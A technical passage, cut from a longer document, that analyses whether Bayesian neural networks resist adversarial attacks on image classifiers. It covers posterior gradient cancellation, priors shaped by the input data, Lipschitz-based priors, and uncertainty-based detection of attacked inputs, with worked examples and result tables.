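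## Does averaging over the posterior cancel the vulnerability?

In the two-weight model, about half of the posterior's models slope upwards as $x_2$ increases and half slope downwards, so their average is almost flat. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argues that, with enough width and data, the off-data slopes of sampled deep networks also cancel, leaving an attacker no gradient to follow. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) calls the earlier result a conjecture and proves a version of it.

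The cancellation is real, but it protects less than the two papers suggest. It applies to the slope at the data, not to the output further away. It also occurs in ordinary ensembles.

### Networks with opposite slopes

Carbone and colleagues start with a network that has zero loss everywhere on the *data manifold* $M$, the set of all natural inputs. Moving along $M$ keeps the loss at zero, so any nonzero gradient of the loss must point off $M$. They conclude that such a network is vulnerable to gradient-based attacks only if $M$ has fewer dimensions than the input space, and then only in directions that point off $M$.

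A smooth loss that is never negative has zero slope in every direction wherever it equals zero. For squared error, the gradient is $2(f(x)-y)\nabla f(x)$, which is zero when $f(x)=y$. The gradient-trained model with $w_2 = 0.8$ has zero loss and zero loss gradient at (0.3, 0), yet moving the input to (0.3, −0.5) still flips its class. A tiny step off the data makes the gradient informative again. The argument is safer if it uses the gradient of the output $f$, as the later proof does.

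Next, we find a partner for each network $f$. Let $v$ be the off-data gradient of $f$ at some input $\hat{x}$ in $M$. Let $g$ be a smooth bump function that is zero on $M$, zero outside a small ball around $\hat{x}$, and has off-data gradient $-2v$ at $\hat{x}$. Then $f + g$ agrees with $f$ on all the data but has the opposite off-data gradient, $-v$, at $\hat{x}$. A wide enough network can approximate any smooth function and its derivatives, so some setting of the weights approximates $f + g$ and its gradient as closely as we like.

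The average may still be nonzero, because the partners might have less posterior probability than the originals. Carbone and colleagues assumed an uninformative prior and reasoned that networks which agree on the data get equal posterior weight. Two weight settings that agree on the data do have equal posterior density under that prior. But the average depends on the total probability of each region of weight space, and the region that computes functions like $f$ may be larger than the region that computes functions like $f+g$. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that the two regions need equal probability, and they prove the cancellation in a different way.

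### The kernel proof

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its *kernel* $K(x, x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. A BNN with independent Gaussian priors on its weights converges to a Gaussian process as its width grows, because its output is a sum of many small independent contributions from the hidden units, which becomes Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The BNN's posterior also converges to that of the Gaussian process.

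For regression, with targets $\mathbf{y}$ and noise variance $\tau^2$, the posterior mean has a closed form:

$$\bar{f}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad a = (K_{XX} + \tau^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}$$

Here $K_{XX}$ holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The coefficients $a_i$ do not depend on $x$, so the slope of $\bar{f}$ in a direction $v$ is the sum over $i$ of $a_i$ times the slope of $K(x, x_i)$ in that direction.

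Now assume that $M$ is a linear subspace and that $v$ is orthogonal to it, so that $v \cdot x = 0$ for every $x$ in $M$, including the training inputs. If the kernel depends on its two inputs only through their dot product, $K(x, x') = g(x \cdot x')$, then

$$\partial_v K(x, x_i) = g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

Every term in the sum is zero, so the posterior mean has no off-data slope anywhere on $M$. The kernel of a fully connected network also depends on the lengths of $x$ and $x'$, which adds a term proportional to $v \cdot x$, but this term is also zero.

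The proof works for any number of training inputs. It also applies to classification, where the coefficients are harder to compute but still do not depend on $x$.

### The same cancellation without infinite width

For a fully connected network of any width, a mirror argument gives the same result if all first-layer weights have the same Gaussian prior variance. We split the incoming weights of each first-layer unit into a part in $M$ and a part orthogonal to it, and reverse the sign of the orthogonal part in every unit.

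Mirroring leaves the network's output on inputs in $M$ unchanged, so the likelihood is unchanged too. The prior density also stays the same because it depends only on the length of each unit's weight vector. The mirrored network therefore has the same posterior density as the original. Mirroring also preserves volume, so every region of weight space has a partner region with equal probability. The 2020 argument lacked this equal-probability pairing. The mirrored network has the opposite off-data slope, so the average off-data slope over the posterior is zero.

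The assumption about the prior is essential. For example, a linear model with two weights might have data that all lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ and constrain the weights to satisfy $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. With equal prior variances, the posterior means are both 0.5, and raising $x_1$ while lowering $x_2$ by the same amount leaves the averaged prediction unchanged. If $w_2$ has four times the prior variance of $w_1$, the posterior means are 0.2 for $w_1$ and 0.8 for $w_2$. The averaged model then has a slope of 0.42 perpendicular to the line, even though the posterior is exact and the data lie in a linear subspace.

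This matters for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their result extends to these networks, whose kernels may weight each coordinate differently. But the model with unequal variances has such a kernel, $x_1x_1' + 4x_2x_2'$, and its slopes do not cancel, so the extension needs a further condition on the kernel.

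### How large are the measured gradients?

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theorem on a problem where the off-data direction is known. The inputs lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the plane, and the target is $0.2x_1^2 - x_1$. They trained networks with one hidden layer, some with HMC and some with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and measured the slope of the prediction perpendicular to the line at 70 points. They ran HMC with three assumed standard deviations for the noise in the targets. The table gives the average perpendicular slope.

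| Hidden units | HMC, noise 0.4 | HMC, noise 0.25 | HMC, noise 0.1 | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0556 | 0.0976 | 0.1127 | 0.4337 |
| 64 | 0.0613 | 0.0702 | 0.0539 | 0.2612 |
| 512 | 0.0132 | 0.0359 | 0.0479 | 0.1234 |

With 512 hidden units and noise of 0.4, the ordinary network's slope perpendicular to the data line is about nine times that of the posterior average. At the lowest noise level, it is only 2.6 times as large. Along the line, where the target changes, the average slope is between 1.2 and 1.6 for every network, so the small perpendicular slopes do not come from predictions that are flat everywhere.

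Bortolussi and colleagues write that the off-data slopes fall with width at every noise level, in line with the theorem, but at noise 0.4 the average rises slightly between 16 and 64 units before it falls. If the first-layer weights had equal prior variances, the mirror argument offers a different reading of the whole table, in which the exact posterior average has zero slope at every width and noise level and the HMC columns show sampling error. Errors of this size would not be surprising, because if each sampled network had a slope of about 0.5, the average of 250 independent ones would typically have a slope of about 0.03.

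The table omits the MAP estimate, so it does not isolate the effect of averaging. The MAP estimate's off-data weights are exactly zero, as in the two-weight model, so that single network would have no off-data slope. The ninefold difference shows that a posterior average removes most of the off-data slope left by ordinary training, but it does not show that a posterior is needed to remove it.

For real images nobody knows the data manifold, so both papers measured the full gradient of the loss instead. Carbone and colleagues used 1,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They averaged the gradients over increasing numbers of networks sampled from the posterior. The components of the average shrank and settled around zero by about 100 networks, faster for HMC than for VI. They also varied network width and the amount of training data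 on "half moons", a toy problem with two interlocking arcs of points, and found smaller average gradients for wider networks and larger training sets.

The shrinkage on images is only weak evidence for the theorem, because averaging any $S$ vectors shrinks their independent random parts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$. Any part the gradients have in common would remain, and an attacker could use it however small it is compared with the individual gradients.

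Some of the small gradients may also reflect the limits of computer arithmetic. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that the networks' outputs before the softmax, the step that converts them to probabilities, were often so large that the computed gradient was zero for a large fraction of inputs. They do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they observe that it does not seem to support the experimental results.

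### What a zero average slope leaves open

The theorem is about the mean of the slopes, not their variance, as Bortolussi and colleagues point out. In their line example, the variance is well above zero both on and off the line.

Individual networks drawn from the posterior can be as vulnerable as ordinary ones. When the data lie in a linear subspace, the likelihood does not depend on the off-data parts of the first-layer weights, so the posterior for those parts is the prior. If the prior variance is $1/d$, those parts have the same distribution as the initial weights that training leaves unchanged in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues. Each sampled network then has the same kind of large off-data gradient that they found after ordinary training.

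In practice, a BNN averages a limited number of these networks, and a white-box attacker knows which ones. Averaging 100 of them reduces the off-data gradient about tenfold. In the earlier estimate for CIFAR-10, the gradient would fall from 0.49 to about 0.05. The step needed to reduce an output of 1 to zero would grow from about 2 to about 20, if the output stayed linear over that distance. That would be a substantial gain against purely off-data attacks, though the gradient never reaches zero.

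The output does not stay linear, however, and a zero slope at the data does not exclude adversarial examples some distance away. Take an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. Give it two noiseless training points, a target of 1 at (1, 0) and a target of −3 at (−1, 0). Its posterior mean at the input $(1, s)$ is

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,(s - \arctan s)$$

At $s = 0$ the slope is zero, as the theorem requires. The prediction nevertheless falls as $s$ grows and turns negative at about $s = 2.8$. An attack of that size is large for an input of length 1, so the cancellation does help in this example. How much it helps in general depends on how sharply the average curves, and the theorem puts no limit on that. (For large off-data changes the choice of prior becomes decisive.)

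Attack algorithms do not need a large gradient either. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a gradient of one millionth produces the same step as a gradient of one, as Carbone and colleagues point out. PGD can start from a random point in the epsilon-ball instead of the original image. This usually puts the attacker where the theorem no longer applies, because the average slope vanishes only on the data. Bortolussi and colleagues plotted the perpendicular slope of the limiting Gaussian process for the line example. The slope is zero on the line but not elsewhere, and its size away from the line depends strongly on the assumed noise.

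#### Averaging the gradients is a different attack

Both papers attack a BNN by computing the gradient of each sampled network's loss and averaging these gradients. But the BNN outputs the average of the networks' predictions, so an attacker should use the gradient of the loss computed on that average. The two gradients can point in opposite directions.

Suppose network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, which changes at a rate of −1 as the attacker moves in some direction. Network B gives it a probability of 0.1, which changes at a rate of +0.2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so its slope is $1/0.9 = 1.11$ for A and $-0.2/0.1 = -2$ for B. The mean slope is −0.44, so an attacker who follows the mean gradient moves in the opposite direction. But the averaged probability is 0.5 and changes at a rate of −0.4, so the loss of the average has a slope of $0.4/0.5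 = +0.8$. Moving in the opposite direction would therefore make the BNN more confident in the correct class.

Network B misleads the attacker because the logarithm is steepest at small probabilities, so networks that are already wrong contribute most to the averaged gradient. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging gradients makes a weaker attack when the loss is convex, as it usually is. This objection applies to experiments that used the weaker attack to confirm the theorem, but not to the theorem itself, because under exact mirror symmetry neither gradient has an off-data component at points on the data.

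#### Real data do not lie in a linear subspace

The kernel proof requires a single direction $v$ orthogonal to every training input, and curved data may not have one. Suppose the inputs lie on the unit circle and the target is $x_1$. The function $f(x) = x_1$ fits perfectly, and with enough data the posterior of a linear model concentrates on it. At (1, 0), this function has a slope of 1 in the direction pointing straight out from the circle. Although the data form a one-dimensional curve, they constrain both weights, so averaging over the posterior does not cancel this slope.

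Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds if only nearby training inputs influence each prediction, because a small piece of a curved surface is almost flat. This expectation is reasonable for kernels that fall off quickly with distance, but there is little reason to extend it to a model like the linear one, in which every training input affects the prediction everywhere.

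The subspace must also pass through the origin. If some pixel has the value 1 in every training image, changing it moves the image off the data subspace, but the network can use that pixel's weight as an intercept. The data then constrain the weight, and its average over the posterior will generally not be zero. Subtracting the mean training image from every input fixes this problem.

A more serious difficulty is that photographs vary at least a little in almost every direction. In the two-weight model with ten inputs, let $x_2$ take the values ±0.1 instead of zero, uncorrelated with $x_1$, and let the target be $x_1 + 2x_2$. The variance of $x_2$ is only 1% of that of $x_1$, yet the posterior mean of $w_2$ rises from 0 to 1, and an attacker who lowers $x_2$ by 0.5 lowers the averaged prediction by 0.5. Posterior averaging removes slopes that the data do not constrain, but a small amount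 of predictive variation is enough to constrain them. For CIFAR-10, the 2,972 minor directions together hold about 10% of the variance, so the theorem's zero is at best an approximation there.

The cancellation also does not apply to attacks in directions that the data constrain. The original argument excludes these attacks by assuming zero loss everywhere on $M$, which no real classifier achieves. Bortolussi and colleagues accept that, with finite data, the gradient along the manifold may not vanish. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this gap in the argument is important, since their perturbations carried enough information about ordinary photographs to train a new classifier.

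### Do bootstrapping and deep ensembles cancel it too?

Averaging many networks does not seem to be enough on its own. *Bootstrapping*, which trains each network on a different random resample of the training set, takes less computation than sampling a posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to fail because resampling creates variation along the data manifold and not in the directions orthogonal to it. They cite experiments by Bekasov and Murray in which bootstrapping did not help.

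The two-weight model shows why. Every resample of the ten inputs has $x_2 = 0$, so training never changes $w_2$. If all the networks start with $w_2 = 0.8$, they all end with $w_2 = 0.8$, and so does their average. Giving each network its own random start would let the values of $w_2$ cancel, but the random starts would cause the cancellation and the resampling would be unnecessary.

A deep ensemble has such random starts. In a supplement, Carbone and her co-authors used 1,000 MNIST test images to compare a single network, an ensemble of 100 networks and a BNN trained with VI.

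| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.69% | 1.45% |
| Ensemble of 100 | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| BNN (VI) | 96.1% | 89.8% |

They concluded that averaging over random starts is not enough to make a model robust. The ensemble's failure is conclusive, but the BNN's 89.8% is only an upper bound. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attack on the group's VI networks for MNIST, robust accuracy fell to 0.07%.

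The ensemble's failure is also evidence against cancellation as a defence, because the mirror argument applies to ensembles as well as to posteriors. If the data lie in a linear subspace, each gradient-descent update to the first-layer weights lies in that subspace too, so two networks that start as mirror images remain mirror images throughout training. Random Gaussian initialisation makes both starts equally likely, so the expected off-data slope of a deep ensemble is zero under the same assumption about the data.

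So the ensemble had the same theoretical protection as the BNN, and PGD attacks still succeeded on almost every image. Either MNIST is too far from a linear subspace for the slopes to cancel, or 100 networks are too few, or the attack used directions and distances that the theorem does not cover. All three explanations would apply equally to a BNN that averages 100 posterior samples.

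## How can a prior constrain the unconstrained directions?

Posterior averaging leaves each sampled network with off-data weights as large as the prior allows, and relies on their effects cancelling. A suitable prior could make those weights small in every sampled network, so that little is left to cancel. The evidence that this matters comes from corrupted images rather than attacked ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that BNNs sampled with HMC often did worse on such images than a single MAP estimate. (*Covariate shift* means that test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.)

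### Weights that keep their prior

The simplest case is a pixel that is black in every training image, like the corner pixels of MNIST. Its value is zero, so a first-layer weight $w$ attached to it has no effect on the output for any training image. If the prior makes $w$ independent of all the other weights $W'$, the posterior splits into two factors:

$$p(w, W' \mid D) \;\propto\; \big[\,p(D \mid W')\,p(W')\,\big]\; p(w)$$

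The posterior for $w$ equals its prior, as it did for the unused weight in the two-weight model. The MAP estimate sets $w$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian. If a corrupted test image is bright at that pixel, every sampled network multiplies the brightness by a random number, while the MAP network multiplies it by zero.

The result holds for any linear dependence in the inputs, not just for black pixels, which are easy to remove. Suppose that every training input satisfies $c \cdot x = c_0$ for some fixed vector $c$. For a first-layer unit with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$, the combination $c \cdot w - c_0 b$ keeps its prior, and the MAP estimate sets it to zero. For instance, if two pixels are always equal, the data can determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior. The proof rotates the input coordinates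 until the dependence looks like a black pixel. This works because rotation does not change an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances. The mirror argument for cancellation relies on the same property.

Convolutional networks apply one small filter across the whole image, so no weight belongs to a particular pixel, and a corner that is always black leaves no weight unconstrained. For these networks, the same result applies to linear dependences among the patches the filter covers.

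Izmailov and colleagues tested the mechanism on fully connected MNIST networks. They projected the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the data, which are perpendicular input directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The HMC samples had almost exactly the spread of the prior along the low-variance components, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 components with the least variance damaged the posterior average but hardly affected the MAP estimate. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 components with the most variance.

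### Worse than a single network

For example, a ResNet-20's posterior average classified 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest *pixelate* corruption, which leaves the objects recognisable, while its MAP estimate classified 69% correctly. On uncorrupted images, the posterior average was more than five percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate.

HMC is expensive, so most of the other experiments use small networks. The table shows accuracy for a fully connected network on MNIST.

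| Corruption | MAP estimate | HMC | VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Change of scale | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

Noise breaks linear dependences between pixels, so the theory predicts that it will be especially damaging. Convolutional BNNs coped well with sideways shifts, which leave an image's small patches mostly unchanged. Having little training data has a similar effect to corruption because it leaves more directions unconstrained. On ordinary MNIST digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy with 50 training images, compared with 66.4% for the MAP estimate, but the two performed equally well with 1,000 images.

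VI did better than HMC on every corruption in the table, although it is the cruder approximation. If the data fix $w_1 + w_2$ but not $w_1 - w_2$, the exact posterior is narrow in one direction and wide in the other. VI with an independent Gaussian for each weight cannot represent that shape, so to keep the sum fixed it has to narrow both Gaussians, which also narrows the distribution of the difference. A deep ensemble avoids sampling along the wide direction for a simpler reason, which is that each member is approximately a MAP estimate.

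### How this fits with the cancellation theorem

According to the cancellation theorem, off-data slopes average to zero at the data. A single ReLU unit shows how that can be true while large off-data changes still do damage. Suppose the unit receives a signal of 0.3 from the ordinary part of the image, plus $ws$, where $s$ is the size of an off-data change and $w$ has a standard normal posterior. Averaged over $w$, its output is

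$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(0.3 + ws)\big] = 0.3\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{s}\right) + s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\varphi$ its density. The slope with respect to $s$ is simply $\varphi(0.3/s)$, which vanishes as $s$ approaches zero.

The mean output is 0.3000 with no off-data change and 0.30004 at $s = 0.1$. At $s = 0.1$ the unit switches off only if $w$ is below −3, which happens in about one sampled network in 700, and in the rest the positive and negative contributions cancel. At $s = 1$ the mean is 0.567. The unit is switched off in 38% of the sampled networks, and because an output cannot fall below zero, the negative contributions no longer offset the positive ones. The MAP estimate has $w = 0$, so it outputs 0.3 in all three cases.

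This needs a nonlinearity. In Bayesian linear regression, as in the two-weight model, the posterior mean and the MAP estimate make the same predictions.

Attacks at the standard budget are small on this scale. If an attacker changes all 3,072 intensities of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, with intensities running from 0 to 1, the change has a Euclidean length of 1.74. If the change is entirely off the data, the first layer is fully connected, and the prior standard deviation is 0.1, the random contribution to the unit has a standard deviation of 0.17. The mean output then rises from 0.300 to 0.303. Heavy corruption goes far beyond this range. Averaging can therefore cancel most of the off-data effect of a small attack and still fail badly on a noisy image, so the two results are compatible. For the same reason, a prior that repairs the failure on noisy images will not necessarily help against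 attacks.

### A prior shaped by the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues propose giving the first-layer weights a small prior variance in exactly the directions along which the inputs do not vary. With inputs shifted to have mean zero, their *EmpCov* prior (for "empirical covariance") is

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

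Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the covariance invertible (not the perturbation budget). Along a principal component with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$. If the training inputs do not vary along a direction $v$, then $x_i \cdot v = 0$ for every $i$, so $\Sigma v = 0$ and the prior variance along $v$ is only $\epsilon$. The prior uses the training images but not their labels. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches.

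In the ReLU unit, setting $\epsilon = 0.01$ reduces the standard deviation of the off-data weight from 1 to 0.1, so the same effects occur at ten times the distance. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the output across sampled networks.

| Off-data change | Standard normal prior | EmpCov, $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 ± 0 | 0.3000 ± 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.30004 ± 0.10 | 0.3000 ± 0.01 |
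| 1 | 0.567 ± 0.68 | 0.30004 ± 0.10 |
| 10 | 4.14 ± 5.94 | 0.567 ± 0.68 |

The off-data slope shrinks in each network, so this protection does not depend on averaging many of them. This is an advantage over cancellation, which is never complete with a finite sample of networks.

EmpCov can also weaken the influence of directions along which the data vary a little, but only while data are scarce. In the version of the two-weight model where $x_2$ is ±0.1 and the target is $x_1 + 2x_2$, the posterior mean of $w_2$ was 1 with ten inputs and a standard normal prior. EmpCov with $\alpha = 1$ and a negligible $\epsilon$ gives $w_2$ a prior variance of about 0.011, which lowers its posterior mean to 0.02. An attacker who lowers $x_2$ by 0.5 then moves the averaged prediction by 0.01 instead of 0.5. But with 10,000 such inputs, a fifth of the number of training images in CIFAR-10, the likelihood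 outweighs the prior. The posterior mean rises to 1.82, and the same attack moves the prediction by 0.91.

#### Results and remaining failures

EmpCov improved the BNNs on most corruptions, both for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made them competitive with deep ensembles of ten networks. For a convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 32.7% to 58.3%. BNNs with heavier-tailed priors, which do not take the directions of the data into account, still did worse than the MAP estimate.

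Even with EmpCov, the BNN was less accurate than the MAP estimate on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images. In the convolutional MNIST network, EmpCov hardly helped with brightness or fog, which shift the average intensity of the image. Adding a constant $k$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $k$ times the sum of the filter's weights, and EmpCov does not control that sum. Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior that pulls the sum towards zero. It greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but did nothing for Gaussian noise, so each prior helped with the kind of corruption it was meant for.

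EmpCov's most relevant failure for adversarial robustness involves misleading features. In Shift-MNIST, a version of MNIST, ten added pixels reveal the correct class during training but not at test time. With a fully connected network, EmpCov scored 86.95%, compared with 90.83% for the ordinary Gaussian prior and 88.70% for the MAP estimate. The added pixels account for much of the variance, and EmpCov allows large weights in directions where the inputs vary. Such directions aren't always safe to use, since the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues vary and predict the label but are easy to attack.

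None of these experiments used an attack. They also give little reason to expect robustness, because EmpCov mostly brings the BNN up to the level of ordinary networks trained with weight decay, which have almost no robust accuracy. EmpCov corrects a problem that sampling the posterior introduced. An attack along well-determined directions would act on the same weights as before.

### Weight decay and smoothness

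Weight decay removes off-data weights without a posterior if training lasts long enough. Izmailov and colleagues also trained ordinary networks without weight decay and found them competitive on corrupted MNIST, because the usual initial weights are already small. When they drew the initial weights from wider ranges, accuracy fell on most corruptions. This agrees with the proof by Melamed and colleagues about attacks orthogonal to the data.

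A prior can also favour functions that are smooth in every direction. A function $f$ has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ for all pairs of inputs. If a network has a small $L$ and a clear margin between its top two classes, a small perturbation cannot change the predicted class. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, test whether a narrower Gaussian prior achieves this. The product of the norms of the weight matrices is a valid Lipschitz constant for a ReLU network. Blaas and Roberts prove that a bound of this kind falls as the prior variance falls for BNNs trained with VI.

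They trained small networks on 5,000 images, attacked them with three variants of PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and reported results for the strongest attack. They estimated the Lipschitz constant from the steepest change in network output between any two test images.

| Prior variance | MNIST: no attack | Lipschitz estimate | Under attack | Fashion-MNIST: no attack | Lipschitz estimate | Under attack |
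|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.0 | 10.0% | 8.8% | 0.0 | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 3.7 | 23.6% | 83.4% | 3.6 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 7.6 | 30.9% | 82.7% | 12.7 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 32.6 | 20.5% | 80.5% | 32.3 | 8.8% |

Reducing the prior variance from 10 to 0.1 cut the Lipschitz estimate about ninefold on both datasets, but accuracy under attack barely changed, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell. At a variance of 0.01, the networks learned nothing and predicted the same class for every image.

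One possible reason is that the margins shrank too. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten, before the softmax, divides its Lipschitz constant by ten and changes none of its answers. Blaas and Roberts doubt this explanation because the loss on attacked images mostly fell along with the Lipschitz constant. But smaller outputs also lower the loss on wrong answers by making them less confident, so the drop isn't strong evidence against it. Their estimate of the Lipschitz constant compares only natural images with each other, so it could miss steep slopes in off-data directions.

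### Priors on functions instead of weights

It is hard to tell which functions a Gaussian prior on weights favors. A *function-space prior* specifies the functions directly, for example that outputs should vary smoothly and be uncertain far from the data. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, which depends only on the distance between two inputs, has both properties. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that this process's posterior variance stays close to its constant prior variance except near training inputs, where it falls. The kernels of wide ReLU networks lack this property, so even exact inference with them can give fairly low uncertainty where there is no training data.

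Imposing such a prior on a neural network is difficult. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) make the activation functions trainable and find that a BNN with one wide hidden layer can then match the desired prior well. But the methods that D'Angelo and Henning review enforce the prior only on a chosen set of inputs, and the network may behave differently elsewhere. For adversarial robustness, the natural choice is the epsilon-balls around the training images. But in 3,072 dimensions, randomly chosen points in a ball are a poor guide to the point where the network does worst, and adversarial training already searches for that point.

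Feng and colleagues attacked BNNs trained with *function-space variational inference*, which optimises over the functions that the weights produce. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a ResNet-18, these networks kept 43.85% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 23.95% for an ordinary network. Under PGD with 40 steps, they kept 5.18% and the ordinary network 4.74%, so the apparent advantage came from the weakness of FGSM.

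### Constraints outside the prior

Some methods add a penalty to the training loss and leave the prior alone. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, train a BNN so that its sampled networks have different gradients. For each image they draw ten networks and compute the gradient of each one's output, scaled to length one. Call this direction $u$. Since $u$ has length one,

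$$\sum_d \mathrm{Var}[u_d] = 1 - \sum_d \big(\mathbb{E}[u_d]\big)^2$$

Penalising the last sum makes the directions vary more between networks, until they cancel on average. The method therefore trains directly for the cancellation that the theorem predicts, and does so at the training images in all directions, not only those that lead off the data.

A second penalty spreads each gradient over many pixels, on the theory that a network relying on a few pixels is fragile. This could make the network more vulnerable to an attacker who may change every pixel. FGSM raises the loss by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, and for a gradient of fixed length that sum is largest when all components have equal magnitude. With 3,072 pixel intensities, it can be 55 times as large as for a gradient concentrated on one.

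On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the cancellation penalty alone gave 55.2% accuracy under white-box PGD, and adding the spreading penalty raised this to 94.0%. But black-box attacks reduced the accuracy of the network trained with both penalties to 54.3%. Black-box attackers have less information and should do worse, so PGD must have missed many adversarial examples. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that gradient masking may be responsible.

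They see no such problem on CIFAR-10, where black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones. Their best model, which also trained on adversarial examples prepared in advance, had 73.2% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.015 and 73.0% at 0.07, more than twice the standard budget. Over the same range, the accuracy of an adversarially trained BNN fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. The best model's accuracy hardly changed as the budget grew nearly fivefold, which suggests that the attack is failing and that a better one would bring accuracy well below 73%.

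Another option is to change the likelihood. In linear regression, an attacker who can move an input by a Euclidean distance of $\delta$ can raise the squared error to

$$\big(\,|y - w \cdot x| + \delta\,\|w\|_2\,\big)^2$$

If this replaces the ordinary squared error, the data constrain every weight, including those attached to inputs that never vary. In the original two-weight model with $\delta = 0.5$ and $w_1$ held at 1, the posterior variance of $w_2$ falls from 1 to 0.04. More data would reduce this variance further, whereas more data weakened the effect of EmpCov. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds posteriors from adversarial likelihoods and reports that they consistently improve robustness. The worst case has no such formula for neural networks, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead trains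 BNNs on several kinds of simulated attack, varying the attacks but not the prior.

### Stable predictions and lost warnings

A narrower prior on off-data weights also makes attacked inputs harder to detect, as in the two-weight model. This matters little if an attack uses only off-data directions, because a change that no longer affects the prediction does not need to be detected.

A tight prior can make an attack harder to detect when the attack also uses a direction that the data determine. In the original two-weight model, suppose an attacker moves the input (0.3, 0) to (−0.1, 0.2). The change in $x_1$ flips the class in practically every sampled model if $w_2$ is tightly constrained, and in most of them if it is not. With a prior variance of 1 on $w_2$, the standard deviation of the prediction rises from 0.03 on the original input to 0.20, so a detector could flag the attack. With a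 prior variance of 0.01, it falls to 0.02, so the sampled models agree more closely than they did before the attack, even though the prediction is just as wrong.

The wide prior works here only because the attacker changed $x_2$ without needing to. An attacker who changed $x_1$ alone would cause no unusual disagreement under either prior.

D'Angelo and Henning argue that the conflict is general. Good generalisation comes from a prior that rules out implausible functions, while high uncertainty away from the data requires a prior that keeps many different functions available. In their example, the data follow a periodic curve. Restricting the prior to periodic functions cut the test error from 0.029 with a flexible prior to 0.014, but the uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. They name the priors of Izmailov and colleagues as examples that specify how to generalise beyond the data.

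Izmailov and colleagues are less pessimistic, noting that deep ensembles improve on the MAP estimate both at classifying shifted inputs and at detecting unfamiliar ones. They argue that a model should not become uncertain about an image that is slightly corrupted but still recognisable. This is a reasonable standard for noise. A correct answer would also be best for an adversarial example, since a person can still recognise it, but if a BNN is going to be wrong, disagreement among its posterior samples is the only warning available.

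Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the prior depend on both the new input and the training inputs, so that uncertainty rises when the new input is far from the training data. Their motivating example is a feature that hardly varies in training, much like $x_2$. In six image-classification experiments, their method was more accurate than three others that account for distance from the training data, but these experiments used corrupted images or shifted populations, not attacks. An attacker chooses the input and can therefore partly control this prior, and a small limit on the perturbation keeps the attacked image close to a natural one.

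## Can posterior uncertainty reveal that an input has been attacked?

A system that rejects inputs on which the sampled networks disagree has to measure the disagreement. In the two-weight model, the standard deviation of the prediction measured it. A classifier outputs class probabilities instead, and an even split between two classes does not always come from disagreement.

### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

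The *entropy* of a set of class probabilities, $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. For two classes the maximum is $\log 2 = 0.693$. If $p_s$ is the prediction of sampled network $s$ and $\bar{p}$ is the posterior average, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H[\bar{p}] \;=\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H[p_s] \;+\; I$$

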